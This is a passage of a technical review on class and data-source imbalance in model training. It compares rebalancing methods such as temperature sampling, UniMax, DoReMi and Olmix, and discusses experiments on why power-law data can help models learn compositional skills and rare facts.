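| before reinforcement learning | 42.9% | 57.4% |
| ordinary GRPO | 42.1% | 59.3% |
| GRPO with class-balanced sampling | 52.4% | 62.0% |
| TARS | 48.4% | 62.7% |

Ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy but not accuracy on rare species. In all four datasets tested, class-balanced sampling was more accurate than TARS on the rarest classes but less accurate overall. Balancing both before and during reinforcement learning helped further. When the model had already trained with class-balanced sampling, reinforcement learning with TARS raised its accuracy on rare squirrels from 54.8% to 60.3%.

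Park and colleagues also tried updating the error rates after each pass over the training data, but accuracy on rare squirrels was slightly lower, at 46.8%. They suggest that the model's accuracy on the rare training images rose before it could recognize new images of the same species, so the updated weights fell too soon. The difference is small, but the explanation matches the robot results, where success on the training examples of a rare skill was also a poor guide to whether the model had learned it.

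Weights can't help when every answer to a question gets the same reward. GRPO then has no better answer to favor, so the update from the rewards is zero whatever the weight. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to 59% of the questions about rare squirrels, so those questions could produce nonzero updates for TARS to amplify.

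## Raising the share of rare material in language-model pretraining

Developers who pretrain language models usually rebalance whole sources of text, such as Wikipedia or everything in Swahili, because they know how many tokens each source has. Rare sources are also small, so raising their share soon means repeating them. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, a model reads a source of 1 billion tokens once if the source has a share of 0.1%, and ten times if it has a share of 1%. In general,

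passes = share × training tokens / tokens in the source

The length of the run matters as much as the share. At a share of 1%, a run of 10 trillion tokens repeats a source of 1 billion tokens 100 times.

### Temperature sampling across languages

mC4, a collection of web text in about a hundred languages, has 9.7 trillion characters of English, over 92,000 times as much as it has of Yoruba, its smallest language. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, describe the standard remedy, temperature sampling. Developers raise each language's share of the text to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1, as Kang and colleagues did with image classes.

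A temperature of 1 keeps each language's original share of the data, and higher temperatures make the shares more equal. The multilingual version of BERT used 1.43, while the later models XLM-R and mT5 used 3.33. At 3.33, a model trains on about 31 times as much English as Yoruba, compared with 92,000 times as much at a temperature of 1. It therefore trains on each character of the Yoruba text about 3,000 times as often as each character of the English text.

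This setting repeats the data for the smallest languages more than 100 times in a run of a trillion tokens. Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes and measured their loss on held-out Yoruba text. The smallest model showed no obvious overfitting, the middle one showed a little, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, clearly overfitted. In a longer run, the smallest model overfitted too, after about 300,000 steps. Earlier studies may have missed the problem because they used smaller models or shorter runs. But at a temperature of 1, the loss on Yoruba stayed far above the loss on English, and using larger models narrowed the gap only a little.

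Temperature sampling uses one setting to control both the balance among languages with plenty of text and the repetition of languages with little. A developer may want a higher temperature to bring Chinese closer to English, which has 70 times as much text in mC4, but the same change also repeats Yoruba's small supply of text more often.

### Capping the number of passes

UniMax separates the two decisions. The developer chooses a total budget of characters and a maximum number of passes, N. The algorithm then goes through the languages:

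1. Sort the languages from the least text to the most.
2. Divide the remaining budget equally among the remaining languages.
3. If this equal share would repeat the smallest remaining language more than N times, give that language exactly N passes. Otherwise, give it the equal share.
4. Subtract what it received from the budget and go on to the next language.

Suppose four languages have 1, 10, 200 and 5,000 billion characters of text, the budget is 400 billion characters, and N is 4. The smallest language gets 4 billion characters and the second gets 40 billion. The other two split the remaining 356 billion equally. The table compares the resulting shares, with the number of passes in brackets.

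| Text available (billion characters) | Original shares | Temperature 3.33 | UniMax, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% (0.08) | 4.8% (19) | 1% (4) |
| 10 | 0.2% (0.08) | 9.6% (3.8) | 10% (4) |
| 200 | 3.8% (0.08) | 23.6% (0.5) | 44.5% (0.9) |
| 5,000 | 96% (0.08) | 62% (0.05) | 44.5% (0.04) |

UniMax had a higher average score than temperature sampling at a temperature of 1 or 3.33 on TyDi QA, a question-answering test in nine languages, for all three model sizes. It also did better on a translation test. English made up 47.7% of the training data at a temperature of 1 and 1% under UniMax, yet the larger share improved English results by only about 1%. Chung and colleagues attribute this to what the model learned from other languages.

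UniMax's advantage over temperature sampling at 3.33 was sometimes tiny. In a run four times as long, the smallest model scored 83.1 with UniMax and 82.8 with temperature sampling. Caps of one, five and ten passes also gave similar scores, at 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8. In a very long run, however, a cap of one pass would leave the smallest languages with almost no share of the data.

### How many repeats are useful

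Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that when a model trains on a single source, up to about four passes over it are nearly as good as new data. Sedova, Seto and colleagues report in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) that a small source can be repeated more if the rest of the mixture is new. They mixed limited amounts of German, French, Swahili, mathematics and other material with plentiful English web text in more than 2,000 training runs. The best number of passes over the limited material rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20.

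Later passes are still worth less than earlier ones. Sedova and colleagues model the value of r passes as

1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

passes over new text of the same size, where r₁ is a constant that they fit to the results. If r₁ is 10, ten passes are worth about 6.9 and a hundred are worth about 11. The last ninety therefore add about four passes' worth of learning, and they take the place of new text from other sources.

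After too many passes over the rare text, a model's loss on new text from the same source starts to rise. Larger models reached this point sooner, though their loss was lower before that. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share of German in the training mix was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million.

Sometimes a source is small only because a filter is strict. In one experiment, researchers scored web pages for quality and compared the top 1%, which contained 26 million tokens, with the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the top 10%, so adding slightly worse pages helped more than further repeating the best ones.

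Making 15 to 20 passes over the rare source works best for that source alone. The measurements don't include how much worse the model gets at English when German takes up more of the training, so a developer who cares about both would probably choose a smaller share of German.

### Choosing shares with small models

Temperature sampling and UniMax look only at the amount of text. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, instead give more weight to sources on which a model still has room to improve. Their algorithm has four steps:

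1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, and at each step measure its excess loss on every source. This is the amount by which its loss exceeds the reference model's, counting tokens that it already predicts better as zero.
3. Multiply each source's weight by e^(excess loss) and rescale the weights to add up to 1, with a small minimum for every source. Use these weights in the second model's loss.
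4. Average the weights over the whole run and use the averages as mixing ratios for a large model.

If two sources have equal weights and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, one step changes the weights to about 0.55 and 0.45. Choosing sources by the second model's loss alone gave worse results.

Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi on The Pile, an open collection of text from 22 sources. They used models with 280 million parameters to choose the weights for the sources, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters using those weights. Its average accuracy on five tests was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default weights, and it matched the default model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

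DoReMi raised the share of all eight sources that each made up less than 1% of The Pile, from a combined 3.9% to 12.6%, but it doesn't specifically favor rare sources. General web text gained far more, going from 11% to 61%, while a collection of mathematics problems fell from 2% to 0.2%. The large model's loss still fell on every source. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable sources need few examples, and that a model can learn much of what it needs for one source from the others.

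The chosen weights also depended on the size of the small model. When it had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, DoReMi gave the most additional weight to a different web collection. The large model's average loss was 1.54 with the weights chosen at 1 billion parameters, 1.40 with those chosen at 280 million, and 1.64 with the default weights.

Later tests have been less favorable to DoReMi. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources and compared several methods of setting each source's share against simply giving all sources equal shares. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for which lower is better. DoReMi beat equal shares on three combinations and lost on three. On a mixture of web text, code and Wikipedia, its perplexity was 48.5, against 41.6 for equal shares. None of the earlier methods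 beat equal shares on all six combinations. The original DoReMi experiment on The Pile compared the method with the dataset's default weights, so part of its gain could reflect poor defaults.

Newer methods can still improve greatly on the original proportions. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixing method behind Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2. The method trains many small models on different mixtures and fits a formula that predicts each test result from the sources' shares of the mixture. It then searches for the mixture with the best predicted average, while limiting how often any source can repeat.

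In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture chosen this way matched the final performance of training on the original proportions in about a third as many steps. The limit on repeats changed the mixture considerably. Loosening it raised the share of software development text and lowered the share of literature, apparently because literature had been replacing more useful text that had reached the limit. Results also improved when the search stayed closer to the original proportions than the formula recommended, so the small models' predictions were useful but not exact.

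### Whether small runs predict large ones

DoReMi and Olmix use small models to choose mixtures for large ones. This often works for average performance. Olmix trained small models and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and found that the mixtures ranked similarly at both sizes. The rank correlation was about 0.90 for small models with 30 million parameters and 0.73 for those with 1 million. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model for a late stage of pretraining beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion parameters. *FastMix* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental support from Shukor and colleagues for transferring mixtures from small models to large ones.

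Other results show that the best mixture can change with model size. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best share of knowledge-rich data grew with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code shrank. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) argues that very small models are a poor basis for choosing the shares of mathematics and code because they haven't trained enough to do either.

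An average score over many tests can rank data mixtures correctly without reflecting a rare skill that no small model has learned. Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model, for example, learned almost no biographies at any share of the mixture up to 25%. A developer who relied on that model would wrongly conclude that adding biographies wouldn't help larger models either.

Short runs can also mislead because they repeat the rare material less than a full run does, which hides the harm from repetition. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed 117 million tokens of highly rated Wikipedia articles with web text. At a share of 15%, a full run of 3.74 billion tokens repeats the articles about five times, while a run one-sixteenth as long uses less than a third of them once. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, training on the articles alone looked best in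 the short run, but this would have repeated them 32 times in the full run, where the best share was 15%.

The solution is to shrink the source along with the run. A run one-sixteenth as long uses one-sixteenth of the articles, so each share produces the same number of passes over them as in the full run. This reduced the error in the predicted share from 85 percentage points to 10 and used about 6% of the full run's tokens. Without this correction, similar accuracy required runs of at least two lengths, which used 19% of the full run's tokens.

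The correction made predictions worse for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 passes, compared with five for the two largest models. One-sixteenth of the articles probably gave it too little distinct text to learn from. Zhou and colleagues measured only the loss on the scarce sources, and their longest run was about 4 billion tokens, so it is unclear how well the correction works at the scale of current models.

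### Keeping fewer facts or shortening them

Raising one source's share of the training data leaves a smaller share for everything else. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mix of web text and 1.28 million invented biographies. Raising the biographies' share to 30% lowered the model's average accuracy on five general tests from 57.4% to 55.3%, and it still learned almost none of the biographies.

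They then kept the share at 20% but trained on only a random subset of the biographies, so each remaining biography appeared more often. The accuracy figures appear to cover all the people, including those left out, because accuracy was just under 25% for every kind of fact when the researchers kept a quarter of the biographies.

| Biographies kept | Times each appeared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
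| 100% | about 50 | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | about 80 | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | about 89 | 39.8% |
| 50% | about 100 | 37.5% |
| 25% | about 200 | 23.5% |

Discarding data helped because it made the remaining facts frequent enough to be worth the model's limited capacity. When the researchers kept 62.5% of the biographies, those were apparently still too rare. At 56.25%, they were frequent enough that the model learned about 70% of the remaining facts. At 25%, it learned about 93% of them, but it could not learn the three-quarters that had been discarded.

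The number of appearances can't explain this result on its own. In another run, Gu and colleagues kept every biography and trained four times as long, so each one appeared about 200 times, as often as when they kept a quarter of them. Accuracy stayed near zero. The appearances were further apart in the longer run, which spread them over four times as much text. Forgetting could also contribute, since a smaller set of biographies leaves less time to forget each one between repeats.

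The second remedy keeps every fact but shortens the text that states it. Gu and colleagues took Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and added a compact line for each person giving their name, birth date and occupation. They kept the combined text at 10% of the training data. When the compact lines contained 10% as many tokens as the original biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often and a 410-million-parameter model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. Keeping a random half of the biographies, without compact lines, also quadrupled the number of facts learned.

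These multiples start from a low base, because the model had learned the original biographies slowly. Both remedies also reduced average accuracy on the general tests. With 20% biographies, accuracy was already about 0.6 points lower than with web text alone, and discarding some of the biographies widened the gap to about one point. The compact lines reduced accuracy only a little further, but they preserve only the facts that someone chose to include.

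Discarding examples at random makes the most sense for separate facts, where learning some is better than learning none. For a skill such as arithmetic, the examples share a rule, and a model that sees fewer distinct examples may memorize them instead of learning the rule.

### Skills that nobody has labeled

Developers have to find rare material before they can raise its share. Even languages can be hard to identify automatically. In the original mC4, only 40% of the documents labeled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest contained no real language. Increasing the share of documents labeled as Marathi would therefore mostly have added other material. Chung and colleagues made the language filter stricter, which removed 6% of all documents but 86% of those labeled as Welsh.

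Skills are harder to isolate than sources, because one source contains many skills and the same skill can appear in many sources. A larger share of mathematics pages gives a model more examples of common calculations as well as rare ones. Gu and colleagues had to replace every document containing the word "slope" in a collection of mathematical web pages to control how often their models trained on slope calculations.

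Finer categories would help only up to a point. Xie and colleagues warn that with very small groups, DoReMi could put all its weight on a few of the hardest examples. Finer categories also require more test runs. The Olmix researchers recommend at least three small models per category, plus three more, which means a minimum of 75 models for 24 topics and about 3,000 for 1,000 separate skills. Even then, the small models might not learn the rarest skills at any share tested.

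## The case for keeping training data uneven

Many questions require several skills at once, and a model can learn more from an example with one rare skill if it already knows the others. This weakens the case for raising the share of rare material, which depends on the model learning a rare skill mainly from that skill's own examples. In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks that combine several skills and got better results with power-law data than with uniform data, even though the tests drew all skills equally often.

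### Experiments on combined skills

In the first task, a model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with four operations on whole numbers from 1 to 50, such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3 (which equals 2), without writing out any steps. Wang and colleagues count each operation with its number, such as "+3", as a skill. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch for 10,000 steps, drawing the numbers either uniformly or from a power law with s = 1, which makes the most common number 50 times as frequent as the rarest. On 100,000 test expressions with uniformly drawn numbers, the model trained on power-law data got about 82% right and the model trained on uniform data got about 64% right.

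A power law could also help by making easy numbers common, since multiplying by 1 is easier than multiplying by 37. To rule this out, the researchers assigned the frequency ranks at random, so 37 was as likely as 1 to be the most common number.

In the second task, the model saw four permutations (rearrangements) of five objects and had to output the result of applying them one after another. Five objects have 120 permutations. A small transformer failed to learn the task from uniform data but learned it almost perfectly from a power law with s = 1.5, again with shuffled ranks. Under that power law, the most common permutation made up 41% of the draws and the rarest 0.03%, compared with 0.83% for each permutation under uniform data.

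The third task used invented facts about 20 or 50 people, connected by 20 relations such as "teacher" and "instructor". The model had to answer questions that chain three or four relations. A two-relation question would be "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Alice?" Only the frequency of relations in the questions followed a power law, with s = 1. The model learned faster from power-law questions in all four combinations of group size and chain length.

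The last task used school mathematics problems built from templates, with two to eight operations each. The power law applied to the numbers in the problems. Here the training data included worked solutions, so the model could write out its steps, and it still learned faster from power-law data.

All four tasks are synthetic, and every model started from random parameters. Wang and colleagues leave tests on real-world skills to future work.

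### The product of hidden signs

To explain these results, the researchers analyzed a simpler task. Each of d skills has a hidden sign, +1 or −1. An example lists k skills, drawn independently, and the answer is the product of their signs. If skills A, B and C have the signs +1, −1 and −1, the answer to the sequence B, A, C, B is −1. A single answer shows whether the number of minus signs is even or odd, but not which skills have them.

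The learner has one adjustable number wⱼ for each skill, starts with small random values, and predicts the product of the numbers for the skills in the sequence. On average, one step of gradient descent changes wⱼ by

η k pⱼ (A^(k−1) w*ⱼ − B^(k−1) wⱼ)

where η is the step size, pⱼ is the skill's frequency and w*ⱼ is its true sign. The other two quantities are

A = p₁w₁w*₁ + p₂w₂w*₂ + …

B = p₁w₁² + p₂w₂² + …

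A is the frequency-weighted overlap between the learner's numbers and the true signs. It is raised to the power k − 1 because the learner can learn about skill j from an example only if it has some idea of the signs of the other k − 1 skills in the sequence.

The learner's numbers start out random, so any initial overlap is due to chance. Its typical size is the scale of the starting numbers multiplied by √(p₁² + p₂² + …). For 1,000 skills, this factor is about 0.03 under uniform data, because a thousand equally weighted random terms mostly cancel out. Under a power law with s = 1.5, it is about 0.43, because a few common skills dominate the sum. If k = 4, the formula cubes the overlap, so the first signal is about 2,500 times stronger under the power law than under uniform data.

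The rarest skill also benefits from uneven data. It is about 81 times rarer than it would be under uniform data, which by itself would weaken its first signal by the same factor, but that signal is still about 31 times as strong as under uniform data.

The second term in the formula pulls every number toward zero, where the gradient vanishes and learning stops. If the starting numbers are around 0.1, this pull is about three times as strong as the first term under uniform data. Under the power law, it is hundreds of times weaker.

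Adam can enlarge a small gradient, but it also enlarges the random variation between batches, which can hide a very weak signal. The transformer in the permutation experiment used AdamW and still failed on uniform data. Weighting examples by inverse frequency would probably not help either, because on average it gives the same gradient as uniform data.

### How common skills speed up rare ones

The formula implies three stages of learning. First, the accidental overlap gives the learner enough signal to leave the flat region where it started. It then learns the common skills. This raises A, which strengthens the signal for every other skill, and is why Wang and colleagues describe common patterns as building blocks. In the last stage, A is close to its maximum and how fast the learner picks up each skill depends on that skill's own frequency, so rare skills are still the slowest to learn.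 By then, uniform data would give the rarest of the 1,000 skills a signal about 81 times as strong as the power law does.

To look for these stages in the permutation task, the researchers sorted the 120 permutations by frequency into five groups of 24 and tested the model on sequences drawn from one group at a time. Accuracy rose first on the most common permutations and last on the rarest.

They also measured the gradient on sequences with one rare permutation. Once the model had begun to learn the common permutations, this gradient was much larger when the other three permutations came from the most common group than when they came from the middle three groups. The theory predicts this, although a large gradient doesn't necessarily point in a useful direction.

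For this analysis, the researchers ranked the permutations in dictionary order (12345, 12354 and so on) instead of shuffling them. The 24 most common permutations therefore all leave the first object in place, and combining any two of them gives another of the 24. This makes the head a smaller, self-contained version of the task, which may make the stages clearer than they would be with shuffled ranks.

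### What the theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that a learner trained by gradient descent on uniform data needs at least about d^(k/2) examples to learn the hidden signs, unless it takes an enormous number of steps. On power-law data with s above 1, about d^(2s) examples are enough to reach a given accuracy. Power-law data therefore has a proven advantage only when k is greater than about 4s.

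With 1,000 skills and s = 1.5, the two expressions compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Skills per example (k) | Minimum under uniform data | Sufficient under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 6 | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 8 | 10¹² | 10⁹ |

The permutation experiment used k = 4 and s = 1.5, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem can't establish an advantage for any task with k = 4, because it requires s to be above 1. The strong first signal suggests that a power-law learner needs far fewer than d^(2s) examples, but that part of the explanation isn't proven. The guarantee also treats k as fixed and leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with k.

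The learner in the power-law result also starts with the right formula, which multiplies together one number per skill, so it only has to learn the numbers. A transformer must learn how to combine the skills as well.

The lower bound for uniform data doesn't depend on the form of the learner, but it applies only to methods that learn from correlations between guesses and answers, as gradient descent does with a squared loss. Another algorithm could treat each answer as an equation about whether the number of minus signs is odd, then solve for the signs by elimination from roughly d informative examples. So uniform data contains enough information to solve the task, but gradient descent uses it inefficiently.

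Other theoretical work finds that training data need not match the test data. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that a class of functions can be efficiently learnable from a different distribution but not from the test distribution, even by a learner designed for the test distribution. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports that training on a mix of answer lengths can help networks learn hard tasks such as parity.

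### How much skew, and in what order

If a strong first signal explains the benefit, a mild power law should help less than a steep one. Wang and colleagues tested five exponents on the permutation task, with ranks assigned in dictionary order. The second and third columns of the table show values from the sign-task formula for 120 skills with k = 4, and the last column shows the experimental results.

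| Exponent s | First signal, relative to uniform data | Frequency of the rarest permutation, relative to uniform data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1/2 | not learned |
| 0.75 | 5 times | 1/3 | not learned |
| 1 | 18 times | 1/5 | learned |
| 1.25 | 52 times | 1/11 | learned |
| 1.5 | 121 times | 1/27 | learned, with the fastest start but a slow tail |

The formula comes from a different task, so its numbers are only a rough guide, but the order it predicts matches the results. A steep power law also has a drawback, as the model with s = 1.5 learned the common permutations soonest but fell behind on the rare ones by the end.

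The order of the ranks mattered too. With shuffled ranks, the model no longer learned the task at s = 1, but it still did at s = 1.5. At s = 1.5, it learned slightly faster with dictionary order than with random order, and it also learned with reversed dictionary order. Making easy or closely related skills common can therefore add to the benefit of uneven data, but it doesn't explain all of that benefit.

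The researchers then made the skew coarser. They divided the permutations into 5 to 60 groups, gave the groups power-law frequencies with s = 1.5, and made all permutations within a group equally common. With 20 groups or fewer, the test loss barely changed in 200,000 steps. With 60 groups, it began to fall, but much more slowly than with the full power law.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer skew makes the loss easier to descend. The overlap formula gives a more specific reason, which is that when 24 permutations share the top group's frequency equally, their accidental overlaps partly cancel. Five groups give about 2% of the full power law's first signal, and 60 groups give about 39%. A developer who makes a few broad categories common, without skew inside them, might therefore get little of the benefit.

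A curriculum that includes simpler versions of the task can also get a model past the flat stretch at the start of training, even with balanced data. When training progressed from single permutations to sequences of four, the model learned the task from uniform data, though its loss still stalled at times. Adding a power law to this curriculum greatly reduced the plateaus and sped up training.

### Repeated examples

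Skewed data also repeats examples more often than uniform data does. In the permutation task with s = 1.5, the most common sequence makes up about 3% of the examples, while under uniform data each sequence appears about once in 207 million examples. Some of the benefit could come from this repetition, because repeated examples can help even when all skills are equally common.

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is 6 for 12 and 18. They counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a model could predict correctly. The number of distinct examples had a large effect on the results of long runs, which used up to about a billion examples including repeats:

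| Distinct examples | Divisors predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 |
| 5 million | about 38 |
| 25 million | 62 |
| 50 million | 60 |
| 100 million | 37 |
| no limit | 27 |

Models trained on too few distinct examples overfitted, while those that almost never saw an example twice learned slowly. Charton and Kempe therefore mixed new examples with a small random set that they repeated. When 50,000 repeated examples made up a quarter of the training data, models learned 67 divisors after 600 million examples, compared with 25 when nearly all the examples were new. Each repeated example appeared, on average, only once every 200,000 training examples.

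The same method made a larger difference when the task was to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Of 26 models trained with a repeated set, 58% learned the task almost perfectly, while none of the 30 models trained on new examples did. On a third task, computing the eigenvalues of a matrix, repetition helped only occasionally, and 9 of 105 models learned it.

The repeated examples were a random sample, so they contained the same mixture of skills as the rest. Choosing them deliberately, for instance by favoring large divisors, helped very little. The model learned about 73 divisors with the best chosen set and 69 with the best random set. In these experiments, the improvement came from repeating examples, whatever they contained.

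*The emergence of sparse attention*, by Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues, offers a possible reason. For some tasks, a transformer must first learn to attend to the few tokens that matter, which takes longer when the data is more diverse. Repetition can speed this up.

In the sign task, the power law's advantage appears in the average gradient, so it doesn't depend on repetition. For transformers, the effects of imbalance and repetition are harder to separate. Training a model on balanced permutations with some sequences repeated could help, but neither group reports doing this.

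An earlier study, *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (Charton, 2024), did vary how often each number appeared in training. Models trained on uniformly drawn numbers learned at most 38 divisors, while models trained on log-uniformly distributed numbers (roughly a power law with s = 1) learned 73. The tests drew numbers uniformly, as in the later work of Wang and colleagues. Unlike in that work, the common numbers were always the small ones, so the gain may come partly from easier examples.

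*Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* also supports some rebalancing. A greatest common divisor of k naturally occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k², so large divisors are very rare. Changing this to 1/k, while keeping the input numbers log-uniform, raised the score from 73 to 91. With completely balanced divisors, models could reach 95, but the balance could also keep them from learning small divisors. The best training mixture can therefore be uneven in its input numbers and closer to balanced in its divisors.

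### Learning from context

Skewed data can also help a model keep two ways of solving a problem. A transformer can label an image by recalling a label stored in its parameters (in-weights learning) or by using labeled examples from earlier in the same input (in-context learning). In-context learning works even for classes that never appeared in training.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained models on sequences of eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. In 90% of the sequences, the ninth character appeared three times among the first eight. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorize the labels or read them from the sequence.

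When all 12,800 classes were equally common, the model learned to use the context but didn't memorize the labels. As s increased and the classes became less even, it memorized more labels for the ten most common classes and became worse at using the context. At s = 1, it did both well. The ten most common classes then make up about 29% of draws, often enough for the model to memorize them, while thousands of rare classes still make the context useful.

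The model did not memorize the rare classes at any exponent. It could label rare characters only when the input contained examples of them, and uniform data taught that ability at least as well. The advantage of skewed data was that one model could both memorize common classes and use examples in the input to label rare ones. Chan and colleagues note that the best exponent may depend on the training setup.

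### Celebrities and other people

Common material can also change how a model stores rare facts. In a 2023 experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography for each of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about some of them. It correctly answered only 4.4% of questions about the others. The researchers then added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", with five biographies each in varied wording and order, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about celebrities. Its accuracy on the original group rose to 86.8%, although the text about that group hadn't changed. With more realistic biographies written by a language model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

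To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's internal representations. Without varied biographies, the model tended to tie a fact to the surrounding text instead of the person's name. For example, it might link a person's workplace to the birth date mentioned just before it. Such a model can recite the biography but can't answer a direct question about the person. Varied biographies of celebrities taught the model to attach facts to names, and it then did the same for everyone else.

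Only similar text helped. When the researchers replaced the text about celebrities with Wikipedia articles and books, the model still did poorly on questions about the original group. A large amount of common material therefore won't necessarily help a model learn rare facts, even if it improves the model's English in general.

This experiment compares a dataset with celebrities to one without them, so it doesn't show that uneven data is better than balanced data. Without any celebrities in the data, accuracy still rose from 4.4% to 70% when each person had five versions of the same biography, with the sentences in different orders. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting important rare text in several ways before pretraining.

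A later test found a limit to what common examples can teach. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) gave each invented person a friend and an enemy to allow questions such as "When was X's friend born?" All 100,000 people had varied biographies, but only some appeared in training text that combined two facts. The researchers tried nine formats for this additional text.

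With the best format, the model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people who had appeared in the combined text but not in the fine-tuning questions. For people who had never appeared in combined text, it correctly answered only about 1% of two-step questions, even though it correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions. A different model architecture gave similar results, but the experiments with additional text used only small models.

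The celebrity effect therefore seems to help models recall single facts but not combine them. However, Karmim and colleagues tested people who never appeared in combined examples, rather than people who appeared in them rarely. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, even the rarest relation sometimes appeared in questions with other relations. Common skills can make a few combined examples more useful, but they may not be able to replace them.

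### Where balanced data should do better

The argument for skew is weakest when each example requires only one skill. With k = 1, the overlap drops out of the sign-task formula, leaving only the skill's own frequency. The table compares the rarest skill's first signal with its signal under uniform data, again for 1,000 skills and s = 1.5.

| Skills per example (k) | Power-law signal relative to uniform |
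|---|---|
| 1 | 1/81 |
| 2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 31 times |

Unrelated facts, such as birthdays, are like the first row. If a model should know everyone's birthday, power-law data mostly wastes examples on people the model has already learned. However, including some people's biographies more often than others' can shorten the plateau before the model recalls any facts.

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) argues that skew can also help with separate pieces of knowledge, because it gives the model an order in which to learn them. In its experiments, loss on uniform data stayed nearly flat until the model reached a critical size and then dropped sharply, while loss on power-law data fell gradually as models grew. But the gradual decline doesn't show that power-law data teaches the model more facts, because a loss that weights facts by frequency starts to fall as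 soon as the model learns the common ones.

Skew may also matter less when a model can write out its reasoning, because a long combination then becomes a series of short steps. Earlier studies found that models could learn to compose permutations from uniform data if they also trained on the intermediate results. But power-law data still sped up learning on the school mathematics problems, which included worked solutions, so writing out steps may not remove the benefit completely. The theory for the sign task doesn't explain that result, because the task has no written steps.

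Even when a task combines many skills, the power law can be too steep. In the experiments of Chan and colleagues, three of the 12,800 classes made up 97% of the data when the exponent was 3, and the model memorized fewer of the ten most common classes than at lower exponents. With 1,000 skills and the same exponent, the rarest skill would appear about once in 1.2 billion draws. A model would see too few examples of it to learn much, however well it knew the common skills.

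## Changing the data mixture during training

Uneven data helps most at the start of training and balanced data helps more with rare skills later, so changing the mixture partway through could combine both advantages. In Patil and colleagues' robot experiments, gradually moving toward equal task frequencies helped much more than fixed resampling.

A curriculum can help by giving a model more examples of a rare skill in total, by supplying them at a better time, or by putting easier examples first, and these effects are easy to confuse. To isolate timing, an experiment has to give every model the same amount of data from each skill and vary only the order. To rule out difficulty, the skills have to be equally hard, or the curriculum has to work just as well when the skills swap positions in it.

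### How a model begins to learn facts

The most detailed case for changing the mixture comes from Zucchet and colleagues, who trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of about 64,000 invented people. In the basic experiment, everyone was equally common. Learning had three phases:

1. The model learns how common each answer is for each type of fact. It soon predicts as well as a model can without knowing anything about individuals.
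2. The loss on facts stays at that level. The length of this plateau is almost proportional to the number of people.
3. The model begins to link people to their facts, and its accuracy rises from near zero.

The researchers attribute the plateau to how transformers recall facts. Feed-forward layers use a person's name to retrieve stored information about that person, and a later attention layer carries the relevant part to the position where the model gives the answer. Until the model attends to the name from that position, the training updates from its errors mostly change how it processes irrelevant words, and it learns little about the person.

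They tested this by transplanting attention patterns. They trained a reference model and saved copies at different points. Then they restarted training from the same initial parameters, but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those of a saved copy, so that it only had to learn everything else. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the reference model attended mainly to words that indicate the type of fact, such as "born in", and little to the name.

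This is strong evidence that the attention patterns needed for recall form during the plateau and that their absence slows learning. The test replaces all the attention layers at once, so it can't show which one is responsible. The model attended more and more to names during the plateau, which fits the explanation but is only a correlation.

### Starting with fewer people

A model can use the same attention patterns to recall facts about anyone, so it can learn these patterns from a few people who appear often. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues drew people from power laws with exponents between 0 and 1. The plateau was shortest with exponents between 0.6 and 0.8, however many people there were. Steeper power laws made the plateau longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

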